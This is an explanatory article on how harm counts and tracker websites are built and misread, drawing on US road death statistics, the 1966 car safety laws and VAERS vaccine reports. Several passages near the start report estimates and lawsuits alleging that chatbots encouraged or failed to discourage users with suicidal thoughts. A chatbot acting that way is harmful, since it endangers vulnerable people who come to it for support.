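# How public harm tallies and tracker websites shape debates about technology risk

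## What a harm count is and how to read one

A harm count is a published running total of harms that people say involve a technology. Government agencies keep some of these counts, and campaigners, researchers and volunteers keep others. Two American totals look almost identical:

- 39,254 people died in motor vehicle traffic crashes in the United States in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).
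- 39,099 deaths worldwide are "associated with the COVID-19 injection", Senator Ron Johnson wrote in an op-ed in KFIZ's *The Story the Media* (2026).

NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, takes its total from a census of crashes that involved a motor vehicle travelling on a public road and killed someone within 30 days. Johnson's figure comes from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database that accepts reports from anyone, according to CDC's *About The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. Under the vaccines' emergency authorization, every death after a dose was supposed to go into VAERS whatever the cause, including car accidents, as the pro-vaccine group Voices for Vaccines points out. So a person who died on the road soon after a dose could appear in both. NHTSA's total also covers one country in one year, while Johnson's covers the whole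 world since the vaccines came out.

A *tracker* is a website or database that keeps and publishes a count of harms. Its *inclusion criteria* are the rules that decide which events are counted, such as counting a road death only if the person dies within 30 days of the crash. Its *attribution standard* is the evidence its keepers require before they link a harm to the technology. *Exposure* is how much people used the technology, measured in units such as miles driven, doses given or conversations held. It is also called the denominator, because the count is divided by it to get a rate. The *background rate* is how often the harm happens without the technology.

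### What goes into the number

Two research teams working on AI incidents separated the same three ingredients in a raw total: Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. As an equation:

recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm is recorded

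An imaginary scooter company provides four times as many rides in its second year as in its first. Each ride is half as dangerous, and newspapers have started to take an interest.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rides | 10 million | 40 million |
| Injuries per million rides | 20 | 10 |
| Actual injuries | 200 | 400 |
| Share of injuries recorded | 30% | 45% |
| Recorded count | 60 | 180 |

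The harm count has tripled even though scooters have become safer per ride. Actual injuries have still doubled, which would matter to a hospital, so the lower risk per ride doesn't settle whether anyone should worry.

Something similar may have happened with chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged the users or failed to discourage them rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about a third. Meanwhile, the cases the team found in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, rose from two to six. The estimates are rough because the team applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. The team's own model gave only a 59% probability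 that use was rising while harm per use fell.

A count can also understate how much a risk has grown. US road deaths rose 7% in 2020, from 36,355 to 39,007, but people drove less during the pandemic. According to NHTSA, deaths per 100 million miles driven rose about 21%, from 1.11 to 1.34.

Comparisons between products have the same problem. Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade* compares at least eight deaths publicly linked to ChatGPT with at least two linked to a caffeinated lemonade that the restaurant chain Panera had withdrawn. More than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week by the time Platformer wrote about the chatbot's mental health figures. Without knowing how many people drank the lemonade, a reader can't tell from the fourfold difference in deaths which product is riskier to use.

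The chance that an incident is recorded is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. One exception is collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, 91% of which reach the US aviation regulator, according to an estimate cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage, with the collision reports that California law requires from companies testing the cars. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22, and the two series barely moved together (a correlation of 0.12).

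People sometimes guess how many deaths go unreported. Johnson suggested in May 2026 that the true number of vaccine deaths could be 100 times the VAERS figure because most people don't report. Wisconsin Watch's *Have COVID-19 vaccines contributed to as many as 3.9 million deaths?* (2026) rejected this claim. Multiplying by 100 assumes that 1% of deaths get reported, and it also multiplies the reported deaths that the vaccine didn't cause.

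### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Suppose 10 million people use a product, and people like them die at a rate of 1% a year. Even if the product is harmless, about 100,000 of them will die each year, or about 1,900 a week. If they use it every day, each death will come shortly after use. A tracker that accepted any death following use could therefore collect many accurate reports of deaths that the product did not cause.

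Vaccine researchers routinely estimate how many coincidental events to expect by multiplying the number of people by the background rate and the length of the time window. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, calculated that among a million vaccinated people, at the rate for Beijing men aged 25 and over, about 43 would suffer sudden cardiac death within six weeks by coincidence. They also describe how Israel, with no such estimate ready, interrupted a flu vaccination campaign in 2006 because four people had died within 24 hours of a dose. The campaign resumed after all four were found to have been at high risk of sudden death because of their age and existing illnesses.

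Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has estimated how many ChatGPT users die by suicide each week. As Fortune (2025) reported it, about 15,000 people worldwide take their own lives each week, and if 10% of them use ChatGPT, that makes 1,500 users. The estimate assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. It gives a rough idea of how many such deaths to expect if the chatbot has no effect, but we can't use it to tell whether the chatbot has one.

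The usual next step is to compare the expected number with the observed one. *Demonstration of background rates of three conditions of interest*, a paper by researchers in Ontario, Canada, treats more reported events than expected as grounds for further investigation. In tests reported in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, this method seldom missed the artificial dangers that researchers had added for the test, but it often raised false alarms. For outcomes that the vaccines do not cause, most of the analyses had false alarm rates between 20% and 100%.

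A shortfall is harder to interpret than an excess. Wang and colleagues compared the four deaths China had reported after its 2009 pandemic flu vaccine with the roughly 11 sudden cardiac deaths expected within a day for every 10 million people vaccinated. They concluded that the vaccine was safe. It may well have been, but the comparison only works if the health ministry learned of nearly every such death. If only 5% of deaths were reported in the earlier example of 10 million users, a harmless product would produce about 96 reports a week. A product that killed 200 extra people every week would produce about 106, still far below the 1,900 expected deaths.

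### Standards for linking a harm to a technology

Attribution standards run from very weak to fairly strong, and much of the argument over any count is about which one its keepers used.

*Temporal association* means that the harm came after use of the technology. Among millions of users, nearly every kind of harm will happen to someone after use, so one such entry shows almost nothing about cause. Many entries together can still be useful. If the same unusual condition keeps turning up, safety officials call it a *signal*, an unexpected pattern that warrants a proper study but does not prove cause.

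An *allegation* comes next, where a reporter or litigant blames the technology. For instance, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI faced seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions. Plaintiffs often know the case better than any outsider, and a lawsuit can make private messages and company records public. But plaintiffs also want to win, and until a court rules, their account is one side of a dispute.

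The *but-for test* is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the technology. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors this test for deciding whether an event belongs in the database. They add that the database records public allegations without ruling on them, and that an "implicated" system need not be solely responsible. So an editor takes the published story largely as given and asks whether the AI mattered in it. That is easy enough to judge for a scam call in a cloned voice. For a suicide after months of chatbot conversations, an editor has to guess what the person would otherwise have done, and two careful editors could guess differently.

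In *causality assessment*, experts grade how likely it is that the technology caused the harm in an individual case. Coroners and crash investigators make similar judgments. The criteria for the top grade can be very strict. In *Adverse Reaction Reporting* (2013), Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, reserves "certain" for cases where, among other things, the patient recovered or clearly improved after stopping the medicine, so a death can't receive that grade.

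The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed 96 reported child deaths after COVID-19 vaccination. The reviewers graded none as "certain", two as "probable" and seven as "possible", according to the trade publication BioSpace. In a letter to health officials, however, Johnson (2026) counted seven "probable" and "possible" deaths combined, and wrote that reviewers had begun with ten and then moved three to "unlikely" or "un-assessable". If the FDA's top grade works like New Zealand's, "none certain" is less reassuring than it sounds. "Possible" is also weak evidence of harm, since the reviewers wrote that something else could explain those cases. The regrading shows that experts can change their assessments even when they have the case files.

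The remaining standard is a *comparison of exposed and unexposed populations*, which tests whether the harm happens more often among users than among similar people who don't use the technology. Wisconsin Watch cites a 2026 study that found no evidence that COVID-19 vaccines increased sudden cardiac death in healthy young adults. It was a case-control study, in which researchers start with people who suffered the harm, find similar people who did not, and check how many in each group had been exposed. Such studies can estimate how much a technology raises or lowers a risk, which no list of cases can do. They work less well when users differ from non-users in ways nobody measured, and when the harm is very rare. For one nerve disorder, Wang and colleagues calculated that a trial would need almost 54,000 people to detect even a thousandfold increase within a week of vaccination.

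A population study also can't replace a case review. It might show that a product raises deaths by a tenth without identifying which deaths the product caused. A pathologist reviewing a case can be sure what caused that one death, but still not know whether the product kills more people than it saves.

### Who keeps counts, and why

Most trackers are official registers, databases built from news, campaign or memorial pages, or lists of lawsuits. NHTSA's crash census is about as complete as an official register gets. But being run by a government doesn't guarantee that a tracker has a strong standard for attributing harm. The US agency that handles claims of injury from COVID-19 vaccines and treatments publishes a table of 14,129 claims, which shows what claimants allege (HRSA, 2026).

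Databases built from news reflect what journalists choose to cover. Mengesha and colleagues note that these databases lean towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or diffuse harms. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, fills its AI incident monitor with articles from outside news outlets and does not endorse their content, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Repeated coverage also inflates counts. When Mengesha and colleagues searched that monitor for chatbot and self-harm incidents in the United States in 2025, they got 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem.

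A campaign or memorial page has a purpose beyond measurement. In the web forum post *LLMDeathCount.com*, brianpeiris writes that the site, which lists deaths linked to chatbots, "serves to remember those who have been affected" and to call out the companies responsible. Each entry in a list of lawsuits points to a filed document with names and dates, but the list leaves out families who never found a lawyer or didn't want one.

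A harm count depends on how reports arrive as well as who publishes them. Under *passive reporting*, a system waits for people to send in reports and does not look for cases itself. *Mandatory reporting* is a legal duty on companies or professionals to report specified events. A system can combine the two. Ontario requires certain health workers to report adverse events after vaccination and lets patients report voluntarily, but most of the system still waits for reports. A legal duty makes an event more likely to be recorded, but it does not help establish what caused the event. The emergency rule for COVID-19 vaccines required reports of deaths from any cause, so better compliance would have added more coincidental deaths along with any deaths the vaccines caused. Wei and Heim observe that a voluntary system meant for learning will fail if people expect the agency that receives their reports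 to fine them.

People keep counts anyway, partly because a single case is easy to dismiss. Any one death has other possible explanations, and the company involved will usually offer one. Similar reports from people who have never met are harder to dismiss, even when none of them proves anything alone. The founders of the AI Incident Database had aviation in mind, where continual study of past failures has helped cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970.

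The other reason is that official figures may not exist. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Rezba, a physician in Richmond, Virginia, began searching obituaries and cataloguing health workers who had died of the disease because, ProPublica reported, nobody was tracking those deaths accurately. Official data on AI harms are also thin. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish those reports. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers, and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control, so it most likely wouldn't cover one teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot.

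## Road death counts and car safety law in the United States

Road deaths are the oldest of these counts, and the one where the technology's part in each death is least in doubt. When a car hits and kills a pedestrian, the collision clearly caused the death. Americans have argued about what to divide the total by to get a death rate, and about how much blame belongs to drivers, cars and roads.

### How the counting began

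The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* starts with 4,200 deaths in 1913, the year employers founded the council as a non-profit to prevent workplace accidents. Early figures were rough. In the 1920s, twenty states did not require anyone to collect crash data, according to the trade magazine Roads & Bridges.

Journalists publicised the totals anyway. The New Republic (1926) reported that cars had killed more than 22,000 people in 1925, including 6,000 children. The total was 10% higher than the year before and almost half the number the country had lost in the Great War. The magazine noted that car registrations had grown by nearly 13%, and guessed that the danger per mile was falling. It was probably right. *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), shows the rate falling from 17.55 deaths per 100 million miles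 in 1924 to 16.98 in 1925.

The New Republic put fast driving at the top of its list of causes, and most of its remedies were for drivers and roads. Safety campaigners kept to that approach for decades. In the 1950s the National Safety Council forecast how many people would die over each holiday weekend, and newspapers ran tallies as the deaths came in. For 15 December 1954 the White House organised Safe Driving Day, on which there were supposed to be no accidents at all, and the council supplied the publicity, as FHWA recounts. (Some states now show drivers the year's death total on highway signs, which may itself cause crashes.)

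The federal census came much later, in 1975, when NHTSA started the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS). State analysts fill it in from police reports, death certificates and other records. It counts deaths within 30 days of a motor vehicle crash on a public road, whether or not the person who died was in a vehicle. NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System Analytical User's Manual, 1975-2023* (2025) describes such a road as "a trafficway customarily open to the public".

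This leaves out more than one might expect. Zero Deaths Maryland's *ACRS Nontraffic Fatalities Definition* (2024) lists the deaths that the state's police record as fatal injuries but that may drop out of the official total under the national criteria. They include:

- deaths in parking spaces and parking aisles, and on roads in gated communities;
- deaths that an autopsy puts down to a medical condition, such as a heart attack at the wheel;
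- suicides, and killings where a driver runs someone over on purpose;
- deaths after the 30th day.

So the definition excludes the eight people an attacker killed with a truck on a Manhattan bike path in 2017.

The National Safety Council still keeps its own count, which includes deaths up to a year after the crash and deaths on private property. It counted 42,789 deaths for 2024, against 39,254 in the federal system. According to the council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates*, the federal total omits 800 to 1,000 late deaths a year and 900 to 1,900 deaths off public roads. Together, these omissions explain at most 2,900 of the 3,535 deaths separating the two counts. The council works from death certificates, which may account for some of the rest.

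Within its own rules, though, FARS is very stable. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* reported 40,901 deaths for 2023, and the final file raised that total by 0.3%, to 41,025. None of the other counts of harm from a technology is nearly as stable.

### Deaths per mile and deaths per person

The usual American measure of road danger is deaths per 100 million vehicle miles: deaths, divided by all the miles that all vehicles travel, times 100 million. A car with four people in it that goes ten miles adds ten vehicle miles, not forty. Deaths per 100,000 people uses the population instead. One equation links the two:

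deaths per person = deaths per mile × miles driven per person

Since the 1960s the first factor has fallen a great deal and the second has doubled.

| | 1966 | 2025 (estimate) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 50,894 | 36,640 | −28% |
| Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | 5.50 | 1.10 | −80% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 25.9 | 10.7 | −59% |
| Vehicle miles per person | 4,700 | 9,700 | +106% |

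The deaths and mileage rates come from FHWA for 1966 and from NHTSA for 2025; the other rows use populations of about 197 million and 342 million. The 1966 figure is partly a reconstruction because, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, federal statisticians estimated deaths in the 1960s from health records and state reports and then adjusted them to the 30-day rule. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the newest estimate, 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles.

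Between 1913 and 1937 the two rates moved in opposite directions. Deaths per mile fell by almost two thirds, from 39.80 to 14.00, while deaths per 100,000 people rose from about 4 to a peak of 30.8 because many more Americans had started driving. In 1937 someone could truthfully defend the car as far safer per mile than in 1913, or criticize it for killing a larger share of the population than ever before.

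Which rate is better depends on the question. Deaths per mile is the better guide to how dangerous a given trip is, or whether a new kind of brake works, but it doesn't reflect the harm from extra driving. If a city builds its new housing farther from jobs, and residents drive twice as far at the same risk per mile, twice as many of them die but deaths per mile stays the same. Deaths per person captures that increase and allows comparison with diseases. However, it also falls when people drive less because they have lost their jobs, which is not a safety improvement.

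Officials can also choose the figure that makes them look best. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that traffic deaths "fell to record lows in 2025". The death rate per mile traveled was the second lowest ever, after 2014, but the total number of deaths had been lower in every year from 2009 to 2015 and again in 2019.

### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 acts

All of these measures got worse in the early 1960s. Deaths rose by 40% between 1961 and 1966 while miles driven rose by about 26%, so extra driving could explain only part of the increase. The mileage rate, which had been falling for most of the century, rose from 4.92 to 5.50.

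Ralph Nader, a 31-year-old lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. The preface cites a 1959 Commerce Department forecast that cars would kill 51,000 people in 1975, and Nader predicted that the country would reach that number in 1965. (By the figures the Federal Highway Administration uses now, it did so in 1967, and the 1975 total was about 45,500.) Most of the book, however, is about car design. Nader drew on crash researchers who had separated the collision of the car from the "second collision", in which the people inside hit the steering column, the dashboard or the windscreen. A manufacturer can do little to keep a car from crashing when its driver falls asleep, but it can do a great deal about the second collision. This gave readers someone other than the driver to hold responsible for the death toll.

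Ralph Nader's best-known example in *Unsafe at Any Speed* is the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car. The first chapter argues that its rear suspension was liable to make drivers lose control. However, federal tests published in 1972 found that the 1960–63 Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars of its day, a conclusion Nader disputed.

People often tell the story of what followed as one of a corporation that brought regulation on itself by spying on its critic. The dates show that this is only partly right:

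- August 1964: Congress requires safety features on cars that the federal government buys.
- March 1965: a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff opens hearings on the federal role in traffic safety.
- 30 November 1965: Nader's book comes out.
- 12 January 1966: President Lyndon Johnson promises a highway safety bill in his State of the Union address.
- 2 March 1966: Johnson sends Congress his traffic safety proposals, with a forecast that more than 50,000 people will die on the roads that year.
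- 9 March 1966: General Motors admits that it has had Nader investigated. Private detectives had questioned people who knew him about his politics and his private life.
- 22 March 1966: the company's president, James Roche, apologises to Nader in front of Ribicoff's subcommittee and the television cameras.
- 9 September 1966: Johnson signs two safety acts.

A federal bill was therefore on its way before the scandal broke, and the president was using the death count to argue for it. The scandal probably affected the law's strength more than whether it passed. Johnson's bill allowed but did not require the Secretary of Commerce to set standards for cars. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, as Congress passed it, required the first standards by 31 January 1967 and made manufacturers tell owners about defects. No one in either chamber voted against it. Ribicoff and others had wanted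 a tougher bill from the start, so Congress might have strengthened it somewhat anyway, but the car companies probably would not have lost so completely without Roche's apology.

Death counts alone probably did not lead Congress to regulate car design. Deaths per person were higher in 1937 than in 1966, and newspapers covered them heavily, but Congress did not act then. By 1966 the death rate was rising again after a long decline, campaigners had research that pointed to a remedy, and General Motors had been caught investigating its critic Ralph Nader.

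The second law, the Highway Safety Act, required states to run safety programmes to federal standards, including an effective system for recording crashes, injuries and deaths. The agencies that the two acts created became NHTSA in 1970, and FARS began in 1975. The FARS count therefore came out of the car safety laws and can't have caused them. One purpose given in NHTSA's *2016 FARS / CRSS Coding and Validation Manual* (2017) is to provide an objective basis for judging whether the safety standards work.

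### Did the standards save lives?

The effect of the safety standards was hard to judge because deaths per mile driven had been falling long before the standards existed. The rate fell by about 2.7% a year from 1925 to 1966, when Congress acted, and continued to fall at about the same pace from 1966 to 2025.

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the best-known case that the standards had achieved nothing. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) starts with engineering studies, which implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without devices such as seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse on impact. Those studies assumed that people would go on driving as before. Peltzman thought people would drive faster because a crash was less likely to kill them, since people tend to do more of something when it becomes less dangerous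 to them.

A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how much they would have to change. Suppose the devices cut the chance of dying in a crash by a share *s*, and drivers respond by crashing more often by a share *d*. Deaths inside cars are then multiplied by

(1 − *s*) × (1 + *d*)

If deaths would be 20% higher without the devices, *s* is one sixth, and the benefit disappears when *d* reaches 20%. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if crashes involving pedestrians also rise by 20%, pedestrian deaths rise by the full 20%. The theory can therefore be tested by checking whether safer cars lead to more pedestrian deaths.

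Peltzman fitted a statistical model of road deaths to the years 1947–65, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, driving speed and the share of young drivers. He then used it to project deaths after 1965 without regulation, and found that actual deaths were no lower. The figures over time suggested that regulation had saved some car occupants, but that more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal crashes had offset the gain. A comparison between states did not show this pattern.

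Critics first attacked the forecast. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected in 1977 that the result depended on which variables went into the model, and that Peltzman had grouped motorcyclists with pedestrians at a time when motorcycling was growing fast for reasons unrelated to the safety rules. John Graham and Steven Garber re-ran the analysis in 1984 and found that modest, defensible changes to the model shifted the result from no effect to a substantial number of lives saved. This is a serious weakness, because a model with fewer than twenty yearly observations and half a dozen trending variables can produce almost any forecast.

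In 1981, Robertson used FARS, the new federal census of fatal crashes, to compare cars built before and after the standards during the same years on the road. He estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978, and he found no sign that the regulated cars killed more pedestrians. Lloyd Orr, an economist, replied that the unregulated cars were also older, and that older cars differ in condition and in who drives them.

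Seat belts offer a cleaner test, but the raw numbers can mislead badly here too. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, reports that 91.2% of front-seat occupants wore belts in a daytime survey. Among drivers who died, 7,870 were belted and 7,535 were not. These figures alone suggest that going without a belt is about ten times as deadly. But people who don't buckle up also tend to drive drunk, at night and too fast. Researchers account for this by comparing two people in the same crashed car, only one of them belted. NHTSA's usual estimate from such work is that a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45%, which makes going without one slightly less than twice as deadly.

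Researchers have also studied whether safety improvements make people drive less carefully. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared states as they introduced seat belt laws and found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no significant evidence of more careless driving. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that NASCAR drivers did drive more recklessly as their cars became safer, but not by enough to cancel the benefit. Racing drivers are paid to trade safety for speed, so if more reckless driving doesn't cancel the benefit even for them, it seems unlikely to do so for commuters.

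Pedestrian deaths have not fit the prediction well either. Between 1975 and 2009, as belt use went from rare to normal, they fell by 45%, from 7,516 to 4,109. They have since risen to 7,080, with little change in belt use. This is weak evidence, since Americans also walked less over the first period, but a large offset should have been visible. Peltzman was right that engineers had ignored drivers' behaviour, and some offset is likely for some devices. His stronger conclusion, that regulation saved no lives on balance, now has little support.

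### Who or what causes a crash

The most quoted statistic in American road safety is that drivers cause 94% of crashes. It comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which Congress authorised and NHTSA carried out. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of crashes involving light vehicles, mostly soon after they happened, and reconstructed 5,470 of the crashes. *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a short NHTSA fact sheet, reports the findings.

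For each crash, the investigators identified the *critical event* that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car drifting out of its lane, and assigned it one *critical reason*. In 94% of crashes, that reason was something about a driver, such as not noticing a hazard, misjudging a gap or falling asleep. It was the vehicle in 2% of crashes, the road or weather in another 2%, and unknown in the rest.

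The fact sheet states that the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain and is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) quotes this passage to criticise the many organisations that treated the critical reason as the cause. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019) explained the definition correctly, but under the headline "Driver at fault in 94% of crashes".

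A man crossing a six-lane road at night might be hit by a driver who has glanced at a phone, on a stretch where the street lights are out, the nearest crossing is half a mile away, and the speed limit is 45 miles an hour. He would probably have lived if any one of these factors had been fixed, so each passes the but-for test. The survey's investigators also recorded surrounding factors such as the lighting and speed limit, but they would name the glance as the critical reason because it came last.

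Visual Expert, a website on human error, points out that a 1979 study from Indiana reached almost the same figure, finding that drivers contributed to 92.6% of crashes. But its investigators could name several causes for one crash, and they also found that the road or surroundings contributed to about 34% of crashes and the vehicle to about 13%. The road's share drops to 2% when investigators may give only one reason and it has to be the last.

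Even if the 94% figure were correct, it would not show that changing how people drive is the best remedy. A collapsing steering column can save the life of a driver who has made a mistake, and that was the argument for the 1966 act. Yet NHTSA repeated the figure for years, including in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles. The makers of those vehicles, who now have to report crashes to NHTSA, liked the suggestion that removing the driver would prevent nearly all crashes. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates transport disasters, asked the Department of Transportation to stop using the figure. She said it was misleading and excused everyone else who could make roads safer, including the department.

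Driver behaviour still matters. IIHS lists speeding as a factor in 29% of deaths in 2024, and NHTSA's current programme relies heavily on police enforcement against dangerous drivers. An official can support that programme without believing that drivers are 94% of the problem.

### "Accident", and the aim of zero deaths

The same disagreement appears in the debate over whether to say "crash" or "accident". NHTSA's policy is to write "crash", although its 2017 coding manual defines a crash as what the national classification standard calls a "motor vehicle traffic accident". Campaigners against "accident" agree that it makes deaths sound like bad luck, but they disagree about what it hides. Drop the Word's *NHTSA Study* (2015) cited the 94% figure as proof that crashes aren't accidents, because people's errors cause them. Mother Jones' *When Cars Kill, It's Not an Accident* (2022), an interview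 with the writer Jessie Singer, presents the word as hiding bad design. The interviewer had fallen off a bicycle at a kerb in Denver that, according to a neighbour, people tripped over all the time.

Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, and many American cities have since taken it up. Its supporters assume that people will always make mistakes, and they hold the designers of roads and vehicles responsible for making sure those mistakes don't kill. The target is no deaths or serious injuries, so supporters watch the total and are not much reassured by a falling rate per mile.

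It therefore matters which deaths the count includes. Streetsblog USA's *Why Does the Vision Zero Movement Stop at the Edge of the Road* (2024) criticizes campaigners and officials for forgetting people who die in driveways, in car parks and on private roads. Including them would have raised the 2021 total by at least 9.3%, or about 4,000 people. That is far above the National Safety Council's range, but some advocates think it is still too low because NHTSA extrapolates from a handful of states. NHTSA's *Non-Traffic Surveillance* (2018) estimated 2,125 such deaths in 2015, 39% of them people outside a vehicle.

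Before 2007, a parents' group called Kids and Cars kept its own list of children run over in driveways, often by a relative who was reversing and couldn't see them. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal government had no figures on such deaths until Congress told the agency to collect them that year. The group used its list to lobby for a rear visibility law, which passed in 2008. Since May 2018, the United States has required a reversing camera in every new car sold there.

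## Vaccine injury reports and the websites that republish them

The CDC and the FDA have run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) together since 1990 to catch side effects too rare to show up in clinical trials. Analysts who enter a road death in the federal census know that a vehicle was involved, but VAERS staff reading a report usually can't tell whether a vaccine contributed to the illness or death it describes. The agencies accept every report and assess cause afterwards. Campaigners against vaccines have often added up the reports without waiting for that assessment.

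### How a report becomes a signal

Anyone may file a report, whether or not they think the vaccine caused the problem. Doctors and nurses must report certain events after routine vaccines, and manufacturers must also file reports. The rules for the COVID-19 vaccines went further. According to FactCheck.org's *What VAERS Can and Can’t Do*, vaccinators had to report every serious event, every mistake in giving a dose, and every case of COVID-19 that hospitalized or killed a vaccinated person.

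Nobody checks a report before it enters VAERS, so almost anything can get in. In the early 2000s James Laidler, an anaesthetist, reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the database accepted it. Someone from VAERS read the report and later contacted him to ask whether they could delete it. He agreed, and wrote in 2005 that it would still be there if he had refused. Obvious hoaxes make up less than 1% of reports. Sincere reports probably distort the count more, because people file more of them when a vaccine is new, in the news or the subject of a lawsuit.

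Staff ask for follow-up information on every report classed as "serious," a regulatory term that covers death, life-threatening illness, hospital stays, lasting disability and birth defects. For a death, the request includes the death certificate and any autopsy report. At most 15% of American reports meet that definition, and many of the rest describe problems such as a sore arm. The CDC put the data online in 2001 and added a search tool in 2006.

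Analysts then look for patterns. In a *disproportionality analysis*, they use other vaccines as the yardstick:

reporting ratio = share of this vaccine's reports that mention the event ÷ share of other vaccines' reports that mention it

Suppose 1% of reports about a new vaccine mention facial paralysis, against 0.2% for older vaccines. The ratio is 5, which deserves a closer look. Analysts can calculate this ratio without knowing how many doses people have had, but it can miss a problem that another vaccine in the comparison group shares, which is called *masking*. Say the older vaccines have 100 paralysis reports out of 50,000, and a second new vaccine with the same problem has 400 out of 40,000. Adding the second vaccine to the comparison group raises that group's share to about 0.56%. The first vaccine's ratio drops to 1.8, and analysts often ignore anything below 2.

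To test a signal, officials use sources such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health care organisations whose electronic records show who received which vaccine and when. Researchers can use those records to compare people who had a vaccine with similar people who did not.

Masking has become a political issue. Ana Szarfman, a data-mining expert at the FDA, warned senior officials about it on 1 March 2021, according to a letter by Johnson (2026), the senator whose figure for vaccine deaths opened this account. Later that month she used a newer method to find about 25 signals that the old one had missed, including ones for sudden cardiac death and Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis. The FDA kept the old method. In a second letter, Johnson wrote that senior officials had told Szarfman to "cease and desist".

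Masking is a flaw, and Johnson's complaint is fair if officials dismissed a fix. It is much less clear that masking hid injuries caused by the vaccines, because a high reporting ratio does not show cause. Researchers were also using the Datalink to monitor some of the same conditions. In 2021 Nicola Klein and colleagues compared rates of these conditions in the first three weeks after a dose with rates in the next three among 6.2 million people, and found no significant excess of Bell's palsy or of clots in the lungs.

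### Two vaccines that VAERS helped to stop

RotaShield was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. By June 1999, nine months after its approval, VAERS had received ten reports of intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. In July the CDC published 15 cases and recommended postponing further doses.

The CDC estimated that American babies had received about 1.5 million doses, and that 14 to 16 cases would occur in the week after a dose by chance alone, so 15 reported cases did not clearly point to a problem. But most of those cases fell within that week, and officials had good reason to think that others had not been reported to VAERS. Studies that compared vaccinated with unvaccinated babies then confirmed the danger, which was very roughly one extra case per 10,000 babies. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that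 October. Researchers later estimated that 47% of the cases had been reported to VAERS.

The withdrawal also raised the standard of proof for later products. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran trials with more than 60,000 babies, and American babies did not have a rotavirus vaccine again until 2006.

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and FDA recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after even fewer reports. Nearly 7 million doses had been given, and VAERS had six reports of women with blood clots in the veins of the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The two problems very rarely occur together, and European regulators had just linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. By May 2023 officials had attributed nine deaths to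 the syndrome, and the last US doses expired that month.

In both cases the count was tiny, but the condition was specific and doctors could diagnose it. A death report, by contrast, can involve any fatal illness or accident, so the total number of death reports is a very poor signal.

### How websites turn reports into death totals

The National Vaccine Information Center, a prominent anti-vaccination group, launched a VAERS search tool, MedAlerts, in 2003, three years before the government had one. OpenVAERS, a private site that appeared during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, puts running totals of deaths, hospital stays and other outcomes on its front page. Both use real government data, but a reader who sees a large number beside the word "deaths" can easily forget that it is a number of reports.

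The total also depends on which reports are included. By March 2023 the CDC had counted about 19,500 reports of death after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, out of more than 670 million doses. OpenVAERS's headline total was higher, at about 34,000, because it included reports that manufacturers had forwarded from other countries.

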